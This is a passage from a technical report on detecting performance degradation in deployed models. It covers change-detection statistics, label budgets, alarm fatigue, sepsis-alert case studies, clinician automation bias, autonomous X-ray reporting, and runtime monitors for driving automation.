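In the worst case, the change comes at the least favorable moment, which for CUSUM is when its score is zero. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), a survey of the field, notes that CUSUM is exactly optimal by this criterion but describes the criterion as pessimistic. The table gives the first-order delay for several changes, with one false alarm per 10,000 labeled cases.

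| Change in error rate | KL | Labeled cases | Days at 100 labels a day | Days at 5 labels a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% to 8% | 0.0081 | 1,140 | 11 | 228 |
| 5% to 6.5% | 0.0022 | 4,240 | 42 | 848 |
| 0.5% to 0.8% | 0.00076 | 12,000 | 120 | 2,410 |
| 0.5% to 5% | 0.071 | 130 | 1 | 26 |

Because of the logarithm, making false alarms rarer adds fairly little delay. Cutting them to one per 100,000 cases adds 285 cases to the first delay in the table. The size of the rise in the error rate matters much more, and halving it makes the delay nearly four times as long.

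For small changes, the first-order figures overstate the delay. A threshold of 9.21 guarantees an average run of at least 10,000 cases between false alarms, but the actual average in this example is about 1.7 million. Staff who know the normal error rate well could use simulation to find the threshold that gives one false alarm per 10,000 cases on average. That threshold is about 4.2, and it reduces the expected delay from 1,140 cases to roughly 410, or 4 days at 100 labels a day and 82 days at 5. The same adjustment shortens the 12,000-case delay to about 1,800 cases. For the hospital in the first section, whose rate of serious error rose from 1% to 3%, the delay at 50 labels a day is 14 days by the first-order formula and about 6 with an adjusted threshold. The ten days assumed there fall between the two.

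The ARL can be misleading because it is an average. A monitor that raised a false alarm on the first case 99% of the time, and otherwise ran for a million cases before raising one, would have an ARL of about 10,000. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026) point out this weakness in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*. They prove that their own monitors also keep the chance of a false alarm within the first m cases at or below m/ARL. With an ARL of 10,000, that chance is at most 1% for the first 100 cases.

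### Why rare errors take longest

The rise from 0.5% to 0.8% is proportionally as large as the rise from 5% to 8%, and by the first-order formula, detecting either one takes between 90 and 100 errors. But errors that are a tenth as common take ten times as many labeled cases to accumulate. At five labels a day, detecting the rise from 0.5% to 0.8% takes more than six years.

If the hospital makes 2,000 decisions a day and labels 100 of them, most of the harm occurs in cases that nobody checks. During the 120 days it takes to detect the rise from 0.5% to 0.8%, the model makes 2,000 × 0.003 × 120 = 720 extra errors. The rise from 5% to 8% causes about 680 extra errors before the alarm. These totals are similar, but the rare errors do more harm if they are missed heart attacks and the common ones are unnecessary blood tests.

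Rare errors that suddenly become common are easy to detect, as the last row of the table shows. Modest increases in rare errors take the longest to detect, and a hospital may well care most about those.

### Monitors that staff can check at any time

CUSUM requires staff to specify both the normal distribution and the changed one. Many newer monitors need fewer assumptions, and they can control the chance of ever raising a false alarm instead of the average time between false alarms. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) explains the principle with a gambler who bets that something has changed.

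Suppose the gambler starts with $1. Each error multiplies the money by 1.6, and each correct answer multiplies it by 0.968. If the error rate is still 5%, the bets are fair, because the average multiplier is

0.05 × 1.6 + 0.95 × 0.968 = 1

Under Ville's inequality, a gambler who starts a fair game with $1 has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching $100. A monitor that tracks such a gambler's money and raises an alarm at $100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often staff check it. The CUSUM score is essentially the logarithm of this money, except that the total is topped up to $1 whenever it falls below that. The top-ups keep CUSUM quick to detect a change after a long quiet period, but they also make a false alarm certain eventually.

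Podkopaev and Ramdas use this kind of bet to build a confidence sequence, a range of plausible error rates that is valid at every moment simultaneously. Their monitor raises an alarm when

L_t > U + ε

where L_t is the lowest plausible error rate now, U is the highest plausible error rate on the old data, and ε is the rise that users will tolerate. It ignores benign shifts by design. In a test on handwritten digits, the only distortion that consistently triggered an alarm was moving the digits off-center, although to a human eye this is arguably the least harmful of those they tried.

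This monitor is conservative because it allows for uncertainty in both error rates. In one simulation, even 1,000 labeled cases from before the shift left a margin of about 2.5 percentage points on the old error rate. With a tolerance of 5 points, L_t had to exceed the measured old rate by about 7.5 points to trigger an alarm.

Detection also takes longer when a failure begins late in monitoring. When conditions can vary over time, the method tracks the average error rate since monitoring began, so a long good record dilutes recent errors. Suppose a model's error rate is 5% for 300 days and then jumps to 8%. With a tolerance of one percentage point, the average passes 6% only after another 150 days, even if staff label every case. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a remedy that starts a new test at every time point and raises an alarm when any test detects a failure. This guarantees a minimum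 average time to a false alarm (the ARL), but no longer limits the chance of ever raising one.

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) adapts the method for use before any labels arrive. A second model, trained on old labeled cases, predicts the first model's error on each new case, and cases with predicted error above a chosen cutoff count as high-risk. The monitor raises an alarm when the share of high-risk cases has clearly increased. The second model only has to rank most high-error cases above most low-error ones. In tests on tabular data, it explained less than 30% of the variation in error, yet the monitor detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false.

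The limit on false alarms holds only if cases that wrongly look high-risk don't become more common after deployment. Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations of this assumption in realistic tests. But the monitor can still miss failures, because if the first model starts to fail on cases that used to be easy, the second model keeps rating them as low-risk. In a test on census data from different states and years, the monitor detected 48% of harmful shifts, on average about 430 cases after they began, and 2% of its alarms were false.

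*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses labels but tries to avoid alarms about benign shifts. Its monitor ranks the model's error on each new case among its errors on a set of old cases. While nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely. The gambler bets that some ranks will come up too often. In the standard version, the gambler wins after any shift that alters the ranks, including one that makes the model's task easier. *WATCH* gives more weight to old cases that resemble the new ones, so after a mild covariate shift every weighted rank is still about equally likely.

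A second monitor that tracks only the inputs helps identify the cause of an alarm. If only the main monitor raises an alarm, the relation between inputs and outcomes has probably changed. If both do, the population has probably moved too far from the old data for reweighting to work.

Prinster and colleagues compared their method with Podkopaev and Ramdas's on three datasets with harmful concept drift. The table gives the average delay, measured in labeled cases, under each kind of false-alarm guarantee.

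| Data | At most 1% chance of ever a false alarm: WATCH | Same guarantee: Podkopaev and Ramdas | ARL of 20,000: WATCH | Same guarantee: Podkopaev and Ramdas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle rentals | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

WATCH is more than three times as fast when the guarantee covers all time. With an ARL guarantee, it is clearly faster only on the superconductor data, but it needs much less computation. Prinster and colleagues have since corrected their main theorem, which lacked a necessary assumption. They explain that the monitor they tested satisfies this assumption, so the results still hold.

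### Why a permanent limit on false alarms slows detection

Limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm costs more the longer monitoring continues. Liu and colleagues proved in October 2026 that under such a limit, the delay must grow with the logarithm of the time already monitored. This holds even for a detector that knows exactly what normal and changed data look like. If α is the permitted chance of ever raising a false alarm, then for large t there is always some moment between t and 2t at which a change has an expected delay of at least about

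((1 − α)² / 4) × ln(t/α) / KL

The proof divides the period from t to 2t into windows of length d. To detect changes quickly, the monitor must be likely to raise an alarm within any window that begins with a change. But if nothing has changed, the probabilities of an alarm in each window can add up to at most α. There are about t/d windows, so at least one has a false alarm probability of no more than about αd/t. An alarm in that window therefore requires very strong evidence, and a change provides only KL of evidence per case on average. As t grows, the limit on the false alarm probability shrinks, and the evidence required grows in proportion to ln t.

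Bhattacharyya and Ramdas show that, when T is large, the shortest achievable delay in detecting a change after T cases is about ln(T)/KL. For a rise from 5% to 8%, the delay is about 1,140 cases if the change comes after 10,000 normal cases, and about 1,710 if it comes after a million. With an ARL guarantee, the delay doesn't grow with T in this way, because the guarantee allows occasional false alarms indefinitely.

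Logarithmic growth is slow, but the delay can grow much faster with some established monitors. Their gambler tends to lose money during a long normal period and has to win it back after the change. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas show that the delay can then grow in proportion to T.

Both groups solve this by adding a new gambler at every case. If all the gamblers share a single dollar, the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays limited. But the gambler who starts at case 10,000 gets less than a hundredth of a cent. The logarithm comes from having to make up that difference. If every gambler gets a full dollar instead, the method guarantees an ARL.

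Liu and colleagues tested the shared-dollar version on simulated scores that shifted by one standard deviation. An earlier method's median delay was 24 observations when the shift came immediately and 216 when it came after 4,000 normal observations. In their simulations of sudden shifts, the new method's delay grew by only about two to four observations each time the normal period became 2.7 times as long. These monitors track a score calculated from the inputs, such as a classifier's uncertainty, so they also respond to benign shifts.

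### Waiting for the next label

A hospital with few labels to spend might check a small share of cases in normal times and many more once something looks wrong. In November 2026, Cao proved a limit on how well this can work. Let b be the share of cases the hospital can afford to label in normal times. If it chooses which cases to label using only the labels it already has, its worst-case delay is at least about

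ln(A) / KL + 1/b

Here the chance of a false alarm within the first m cases is at most m/A. This is a stricter condition than an ARL guarantee, which isn't enough for this result because a monitor can satisfy it and still nearly always raise an alarm at once. KL compares the changed error rate with the highest acceptable one, which may be above the normal rate.

The extra 1/b is the wait for the next label. If the hospital labels one case in 100 and a change occurs just after a labeled case, the next 99 cases pass without a label that could reveal it. Cao proved that using past labels to decide which cases to label cannot avoid a worst-case wait of about this length.

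With an acceptable limit of 5%, a changed rate of 8%, A = 10,000 and b = 1%, the bound is 1,140 + 100 = 1,240 cases. A hospital that kept labeling only 1% of cases after the change would need about 114,000 cases. The bound is much lower because it allows for labeling every case once the hospital suspects a problem. Nobody yet knows whether a policy based only on past labels can reach it.

Monitoring the inputs for changes can remove the wait because the hospital sees every input, labeled or not. Cao's trigger compares each recent block of inputs with normal ones and requests a label for every case while the two look different. In a simulation where the error rate rose from 7% to 14%, past the 10% limit, the trigger's delay stayed near 1,300 cases as fewer labels were allowed. The delay for the fastest of 12 policies that used only past labels grew from 4,692 cases to 20,601.

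The trigger works badly when errors rise without a change in the inputs. On census income data with a 1% budget, it missed such a rise in 153 of 500 runs of 200,000 cases each. A policy based on past labels detected the rise every time, after 4,906 cases on average. Splitting the budget between the two took 9,614 cases, but was almost exactly as fast as the trigger alone when the inputs changed.

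The trigger's label budget applies only while the inputs look normal, and after a harmless shift it keeps requesting labels that show nothing wrong. When Cao moved the California income model to Washington, DC, where it made fewer errors, the trigger requested over 99.7% of all labels. At that rate, a hospital with 2,000 decisions a day would go from 20 checks a day to nearly 2,000. Cao also tried a version that resets itself after a shift. It requested fewer labels in DC, but Cao tested it only on the income data.

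### Gradual drift

Lorden's bound and the October 2026 bound both assume a sudden change. Suppose the error rate instead climbs steadily from 5% to 8% over a year, and staff label 100 cases a day. The CUSUM score described above, designed for a jump to 8%, tends to rise only when the error rate is above 6.4%, which happens on day 169. The score then takes about another 67 days to reach a threshold of 9.21, so the alarm comes around day 236, compared with day 11 after a sudden jump. At 2,000 decisions a day, the model has made about 4,600 extra errors by the time of the alarm, compared with 680 after the jump. If the same rise took five years, the alarm would come after about 1,000 days.

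Designing the score for a smaller rise helps it detect a gradual increase sooner. If staff set p₁ to 6% instead of 8%, the score begins to climb once the error rate passes 5.5%, and the alarm comes around day 167. But a sudden jump to 8% would then take 19 days to detect instead of 11. Staff can run several scores with different values of p₁ and average the evidence, as Cao does. Averaging two scores delays the alarm by at most ln 2/KL, or about 86 cases for the jump to 8%.

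A monitor can miss gradual drift entirely if its baseline moves with the data. Suppose staff label 3,000 cases a month and compare each month's error rate with the previous month's, while the true rate rises by 0.25 points a month. The difference between two months' measured rates has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so no single comparison is likely to stand out, even though the error rate rises by more than half over a year.

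Kuang and Xia (2026) note in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* that when a monitor adds new cases to its reference data, cases from after a change make later ones look less unusual. They therefore keep the reference set fixed, but they prove that a fixed set of limited size caps the chance of detecting a shift for any method that makes no assumptions about the distribution. A hospital that wants to detect slow drift therefore needs to keep a large set of labeled cases from when it last knew the model worked.

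## What people do with alarms

A fast alarm helps only if somebody acts on it. Hospital staff receive alerts from a model about patients, for example that someone may be developing sepsis, and alarms from a monitor about the model itself, for example that its error rate has risen. A sudden change in the number of alerts can also partly serve as an alarm, because it suggests that something has happened to the model or to the patients. One American hospital switched off its sepsis model in April 2020 because of such a change.

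### The sepsis alerts of spring 2020

Hundreds of US hospitals have used the Epic Sepsis Model, which comes with Epic Systems' health-record software. Nurses at the University of Michigan's hospital complained of too many alerts soon after the first Covid-19 patients arrived. The hospital paused the alerts between three and four weeks after its first Covid-19 admission.

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later counted the alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's. They aligned the hospitals by the date of their first Covid-19 case and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

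| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between the first row and the three-week mark, the number of patients fell by 35% while the number of alerts rose by 43%. One week after the first case, a hospital that counted only alerts would not have noticed that a larger share of patients had one, because the fall in patient numbers offset the increase.

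Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, which kept many healthier patients away, but this explains only part of the rise. Even if none of the 3,525 absent patients would have triggered an alert, 953 alerts a day among the remaining 6,634 patients would have been a rate of 14%, not 21%. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from patients who were sicker than usual or whom the model misjudged.

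It is unclear whether the Michigan alerts had become less accurate or only more of a burden. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) call the alerts spurious and blame a change in the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis, which this report calls concept drift. One of them chaired the hospital committee that took the model out of use. But Wong and colleagues didn't measure accuracy, and they point out that even correct alerts can be disruptive when staff are short of time. Many of the Covid-19 patients really were in danger. The nurses' complaints therefore showed that the alerts had become a burden, but they are weaker evidence that the model was failing than a measured rise in errors would be. Switching the model off may still have been right, since hospitals had built their response to sepsis alerts around bacterial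 infections.

### Why missing alerts go unnoticed

If the pandemic had lowered the model's scores instead, the nurses would have had fewer interruptions, and probably no one would have complained. Staff notice extra alerts because they create work, but a missed case adds no work at the time, and staff don't know which patients should have had an alert. They therefore seem likely to report a model that warns too often much sooner than one that warns too rarely.

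The best direct evidence for this comes from older, rule-based alerts. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) investigated four faults at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston and estimated how many alerts each had added or removed.

| Alert | Cause | Effect | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on the heart drug amiodarone | Another system changed the drug's internal code | 9,774 alerts missing | Over three years |
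| Lead test for two-year-olds | Somebody edited the rule, apparently by mistake | 176,708 alerts missing | 850 days |
| Reminders of many kinds | Software upgrade | 859,182 extra alerts | A few days |
| Antiplatelet drugs for heart patients | A drug database failed after a restart | 69,592 extra alerts | 19 days |

Users reported both floods of extra alerts almost at once, but nobody reported the missing alerts. In one of the floods, an alert recommended a mammogram for a healthy two-month-old boy. Wright found the amiodarone fault by chance, when the alert did not appear during a software demonstration. The fault had been especially hard to notice because patients already on the drug kept the old code, so the number of alerts fell gradually as new patients took their place. The lead alert stopped and started working again before anyone noticed. The team discovered the gap only when they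 plotted the daily counts of all 201 active alerts.

Four faults at one hospital are a small sample, and a rule that stops working is simpler than a model that gets worse. But the pattern probably holds more widely. Wright and colleagues also surveyed 29 senior doctors responsible for hospital software, and 24 had learned of malfunctions from users, but only 9 through ongoing tests and 6 through reports on alert performance. The survey wasn't representative, and it leaves out faults that nobody found. At Brigham and Women's, users often knew about a fault when the software developers and safety managers did not, so even a failure that users notice can last if their complaints don't reach someone who can fix it.

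The sepsis model could miss many patients without drawing complaints. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, cites a test at a large academic hospital in which the model missed two-thirds of sepsis patients while raising alerts in 18% of all hospitalizations. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 visits to two emergency departments in Houston during 2023. Of 5,433 patients with sepsis, 3,180, or about nine a day, never triggered an alert. For those who did, the alert came after the onset of sepsis half the time.

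The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if someone had ordered blood cultures and antibiotics. Doctors had therefore suspected an infection in all 3,180 patients without the model's help, and had little reason to report a missing alert. The figures exclude any patient whom both the model and the doctors missed. The study has no earlier period for comparison, so the model may have been this weak in Houston from the start.

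### False alerts in the second version

Epic has since released a second version, which scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested it on 31,951 hospitalizations at three hospitals around Boston, 1,049 of which involved sepsis. They counted a score of 25 or more as an alert.

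Evaluations of such a model usually count each hospitalization once. They use the highest score from the eight hours before sepsis began or, if the patient didn't develop sepsis, the highest score of the whole stay, so a patient who triggers ten false alerts in three days counts as only one false alert. Tuttle and colleagues also evaluated the predictions one at a time, which is closer to how nurses encounter them. Every hour, they took the highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight.

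| | Per hospitalization | Per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Precision (positive predictive value) | 14.5% | 4% |
| False alerts for each true one | 6 | 24 |

Hospitals often let staff mute a patient's alerts for several hours. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute after every alert, the AUROC per prediction fell to 0.53, hardly better than chance. They suggest that patients who later develop sepsis often trigger a false alert first, and the mute that follows suppresses the later, correct alert.

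These results may be worse than what other hospitals would see. Tuttle and colleagues tested the general version of the model, not one adjusted to local patients, and they cite a study of four other hospital systems that found an AUROC per prediction of 0.75 to 0.85 with a 12-hour window. Clinicians also couldn't see the model's scores, so the study can't show how they would have responded.

Low precision makes alerts much less useful for noticing that the model itself is failing. At a precision of 4%, 96 of every 100 alerts are false. If a shift halves the precision, 98 are false, and a nurse is unlikely to notice the difference even though half the correct warnings are gone.

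A hospital could instead count how often staff override an alert, but people override alerts for many reasons. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* reports that doctors overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. In 650 of those cases, the reason they chose was that they would measure the blood pressure again, review the chart or talk to the patient. None of these implies that the alert was wrong. There were only 98 free-text comments, but they were more informative and included outright disagreement with the recommendation.

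Ignoring alerts can do harm when the model is good. The review *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on a TREWS sepsis alert within three hours than when they left it unaddressed. But clinicians chose which alerts to act on, so differences between the patients may explain some of the gap.

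### The arithmetic of alarm fatigue

People who receive many false warnings respond to all warnings more slowly, or stop responding. This is called alarm fatigue, and it affects engineers who monitor models as well as nurses.

Suppose a hospital group runs 50 models. Each suffers one harmful shift every two years, and its monitor has an 80% chance of detecting it. Each monitor also has a 2% chance of a false alarm in any week. In a year, the group can expect

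true alarms = 50 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 20

false alarms = 50 × 52 × 0.02 = 52

Only 20 of the 72 alarms (28%) are true, even with a 2% false-alarm rate. Harmful shifts are rare and the monitors run every week, so false alarms have far more chances to occur than true ones. Sepsis alerts have low precision for the same reason.

Now suppose each monitor tests each of 20 independent inputs, with a 2% chance of a false alarm per test, and the chance of detecting a harmful shift stays the same. False alarms rise to 52 × 20 = 1,040 a year, and about 2% of all alarms are true. The team gets about 20 alarms a week and a true one only every two or three weeks. If an investigation takes two hours, the first arrangement requires 144 hours a year and the second 2,120, which is more than one person's full-time job.

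Giving each input a twentieth of the false-alarm rate, or 0.1%, would bring the total back to about 52, but the monitors would detect some harmful shifts later or not at all. Making false alarms ten times rarer than in the first arrangement would raise the share of alarms that are true to 79%, though detection would take somewhat longer.

Monitors that track only inputs also raise alarms for benign shifts, which lowers the share of alarms that are true. If every model also has two benign shifts a year and its monitor detects 80% of them, the team gets another 80 alarms, and the true share in the first arrangement falls from 28% to 13%. Each of these alarms looks like any other false alarm to the person who investigates it and finds the model working normally.

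A team that found nothing wrong after the last ten alarms will probably not investigate the next one immediately. In the hospital example from the first section, which had 40 excess errors a day, every week that staff put off investigating adds another 280. Some teams will turn the alarm off, as Meta's engineers did with their alert for blank inputs.

### Removing the human reader

When a radiologist reads every image that an AI system has assessed, the radiologist's disagreements with the system provide labels without extra work. If the system starts classifying obviously abnormal X-rays as normal, the radiologist is likely to notice. There is no such check when the system reports on its own.

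Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, consider what would happen if British hospitals let AI report normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. UK law currently forbids this proposal because a human has to sign every report. Good News For The UK's *Government invests £20m to roll out AI for NHS chest X-ray analysis* (2026) describes a rollout in which AI is to serve as a second check for radiologists in every English NHS trust by 2029. Blake (2026), in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports*, says that elsewhere in Europe, a certificate issued in September 2026 already allows Vara's system to report normal breast screens in 32 countries without a radiologist's direct review.

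The case for autonomy is that patients are already waiting for reports, and a late report can harm them as surely as a wrong one. Nash and colleagues cite a 30% shortage of radiologists in the UK and an estimated 330,000 X-rays that have waited more than 30 days for a report.

But hospitals would lose the discrepancy audits in which they compare readers' conclusions. Nash and colleagues doubt that reports of harm could replace these audits, because people seldom report problems with medical devices. They suggest that radiologists reread a random selection of the X-rays the system has classified as normal. Radiologists might also become worse at this, because someone who sees only abnormal images can lose the sense of what a normal one looks like, and trainees might never fully acquire it.

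A radiologist also knows things that a system may not use. A lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may still need a CT scan after a clear X-ray, and a report marked only "normal" could end the investigation too early.

### How good a detector is human review?

Many experiments suggest that people often don't notice a system's mistakes, although everything above assumes that the human reader would. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's answer even when other information contradicts it.

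*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. The figures were 81% and 25% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82% and 46% for very experienced ones. The AI was simulated, and few real products are wrong 30% of the time, so these figures don't carry over directly to practice.

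Other experiments found smaller effects in the same direction. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians diagnosed 62.5% of cases correctly when the AI was right and 40% when it was wrong. They also tended to be more confident with the AI than without it, whether or not it was right. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, the participants, mostly nurses, trusted incorrect recommendations less on average but still accepted half of them. The same paper contrasts this with an experiment on 223 dermatologists, who relied mostly on their own judgment.

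Training doesn't seem to prevent AI errors from misleading doctors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarizes a trial with 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. Those whose ChatGPT answers contained deliberate errors reasoned significantly worse than those who got error-free answers.

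A warning on doubtful cases may help. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained doctors six cases with ChatGPT's recommendations, three of which contained serious errors. Some of the doctors also saw a reminder of how accurate ChatGPT is in tests and, for each case, a colored traffic light based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than doctors who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). But if the other models make the same mistake as ChatGPT, the light will presumably stay green.

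People can also distrust a model that is working. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found over-reliance or a related bias in ten of them. It also describes clinicians who dismissed alerts, and others who stopped trusting a system after seeing it make an error, even though it was performing as expected. Complaints from such users about the system would be false alarms.

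Even so, a poor detector that checks every case can be better than a perfect one that checks very few. Suppose a hospital takes 500 chest X-rays a day, of which 100 are abnormal. The AI clears half of the normal ones and misses 1% of the abnormal ones, which is within the range of results that Nash and colleagues cite. It therefore clears about 200 X-rays a day, one of which (0.5%) is abnormal. Then a new X-ray machine raises the miss rate to 4%, and about 2% of the cleared X-rays are abnormal. The table shows the time until an alarm, calculated with the first-order formula from the previous section and a rate of one false alarm per 10,000 checked images.

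| Share of the AI's misses the reader catches | Reader checks all 200 a day | Reader checks 10 a day |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4 days | 72 days |
| Three-quarters | 5 days | 96 days |
| One-quarter | 14 days | 289 days |

The lowest catch rate is about what moderately experienced radiologists managed in the mammogram experiment. The middle rate resembles a result that *Black Box Warning* cites from ordinary practice, where clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases. A reader who checks every image but catches only a quarter of the misses still reveals the change in 14 days, while a perfect reader who checks a 5% sample needs 72. Over those 72 days, the AI would miss about 215 more abnormal X-rays than it would have before the change. A reader who checks every image would also catch some of those misses in time to help the patient.

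Checking everything takes 20 times as much work, however, which is the work that autonomous reporting should save. A hospital that can check only a sample needs its readers to catch as much as possible, so they shouldn't know the AI's result. Hiding it is difficult if the sample consists only of X-rays the AI has classified as normal. Mixing these X-rays into radiologists' ordinary lists would hide the result and give the radiologists the regular practice with normal images that Nash and colleagues want them to keep.

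The times in the table also assume that somebody counts the disagreements. A radiologist who overrules the AI may write the correct report without recording the disagreement, and then the hospital learns nothing about the model. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a review, recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision. Once the hospital knew the right answer, it could then see how often the AI led a clinician to change a correct decision to a wrong one. But clinicians would have to decide before looking at the AI's result, which takes up some of the time the AI was meant to save.

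## When only seconds are available: driving automation

In the hospital example, 45 days passed between the laboratory update and the repair. In a car travelling at 30 meters per second (108 km/h), the same stages have to fit into the few seconds before the car reaches whatever is in front of it, which leaves no time to wait for labels or ask for a second check. The car therefore needs a runtime monitor, a component that continuously assesses whether the model is reliable during the drive, and the driver or the software has to respond to its alarm at once.

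### A time budget for faults

Car makers already budget time in this way for broken components. ISO 26262, the international functional-safety standard for road vehicles, defines a fault tolerant time interval. This is the shortest time in which a fault could lead to a hazardous event if no safety mechanism stepped in. Detection and reaction together have to take less time than that:

fault detection time + fault reaction time < fault tolerant time interval

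Suppose a faulty steering motor can pull a car out of its lane within 200 milliseconds, and cutting the motor's power takes 50 milliseconds. That leaves less than 150 milliseconds to detect the fault.

The software detects some faults only when it runs a test. If it tests every T seconds and a fault is equally likely to occur at any moment, the fault stays undetected for T/2 on average. Engineers use this rule with IEC 61508, the general standard for safety electronics, and the same rule gives the λT/2 for the seized valve in the first section.

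An average is good enough for the valve because an emergency is about equally likely at any time. It would be misleading in the steering example because the hazard follows directly from the fault. A test every 200 milliseconds has an average detection time of 100 milliseconds, which is within the budget of 150, but a quarter of faults would occur so soon after a test that the next test would come too late. The interval between tests therefore has to be shorter than 150 milliseconds.

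### Why fog is not a fault

A camera pointed at a low sun may have a clean lens, deliver each image on time and pass every self-test, but still not show the stopped car ahead. Testing the electronics a hundred times a second wouldn't help, because nothing in them has failed. Glare and fog are covariate shifts for the model that interprets the images.

ISO 21448, a companion standard from 2022 on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards of this kind, which remain when every part works as designed but the design has limits. In the standard, such a limit is a functional insufficiency, and the circumstances that expose it are a triggering condition. In the example, the insufficiency is the camera's inability to handle very bright and very dark areas at once, and the triggering condition is the low sun. The standard also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a driver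 who stops watching the road.

Developers who follow ISO 21448 sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. For a known hazard such as glare, they can add a different type of sensor, forbid use in those conditions, or have the car detect the glare and respond. To find unknown hazards, they have to test widely and keep collecting evidence after the cars are on the road. As with the laboratory update, nobody can calculate the danger in advance from a failure rate.

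The time budget still applies. It starts when the camera can no longer see well enough, and the car has to reach a safe state before it reaches an obstacle.

### What a runtime monitor does

The monitor first measures something that changes when the camera sees less, such as image contrast, the share of completely white pixels, the distance at which lane markings are still visible, or one of the scores for unfamiliar inputs described earlier. Software then compares the measurement with a threshold, and usually waits until several images in a row are past it before warning the driver with a light, a sound or a vibration. Finally, either the driver takes over or the car switches to a fallback, such as slowing down, leaving a larger gap or stopping at the roadside.

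The monitor waits for several images to avoid false alarms. At ten images a second, it checks 36,000 images an hour, so a false-alarm rate of only 0.1% per image would produce 36 false warnings an hour. Requiring five flagged images in a row removes most of these, but not all, because consecutive images are so similar that one patch of glare on a wet road can cause the monitor to flag all five. The requirement also delays a correct warning by 0.4 seconds, during which the car travels 12 meters.

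Researchers have tested several such monitors in simulators. In 2020, Andrea Stocco and colleagues published tests of SelfOracle, which uses a neural network trained to compress and rebuild images from ordinary drives. The network rebuilds unfamiliar images less accurately, and the monitor raises an alarm when the error is too large. SelfOracle predicted 77% of the times a simulated car crashed or left the road, up to six seconds ahead. ThirdEye, a later monitor from the same line of work, tracks which parts of the image the driving model responds to. It predicted 98%, up to three seconds ahead. In 2024, Ruben Grewal, Paolo Tonella and Stocco reported that a monitor based on disagreement between several separately trained networks detected most failures several seconds ahead with no false alarms.

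These are good results for an easy version of the problem. The driving models were small networks that steered a car around a simulated track, and graphics software generated the weather. "Up to six seconds" is also the best case, while a safety budget depends on the worst case. A short test without false alarms is weak evidence of how many a large fleet would produce. If a monitor raises none in ten hours of driving, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3 an hour (the upper 95% confidence limit). At that rate, three million cars each driven for an hour a day would produce about 900,000 false alarms a day.

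### Five seconds at 30 meters per second

Suppose the sun blinds a car's camera when a stopped vehicle is 150 meters ahead. At 30 meters per second, the car would hit it in 5 seconds. If the monitor detects the glare after 2 seconds and alerts the driver 0.5 seconds later, the driver has 2.5 seconds and 75 meters left.

That is less than drivers typically need just to react. In a 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies of drivers taking over from automation, Bo Zhang and colleagues found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. The averages in individual experiments ranged from under a second to almost 20 seconds. Drivers responded faster in urgent situations and when the request came as a sound or vibration instead of only a visual signal. They were slower if they had been holding a phone or looking away from the road. Without urgency, drivers can take much longer. In a simulator experiment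 that Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton published in 2017, drivers who could take over in their own time needed between about 2 and 26 seconds.

The driver also needs room to brake. A car braking hard on a dry road slows by about 8 meters per second every second, so from speed v it needs v²/16 meters to stop. At 30 meters per second, that is 56 meters. The alert comes with 75 meters left, so the driver has only 19 meters in which to react, and the car covers that distance in about 0.6 seconds.

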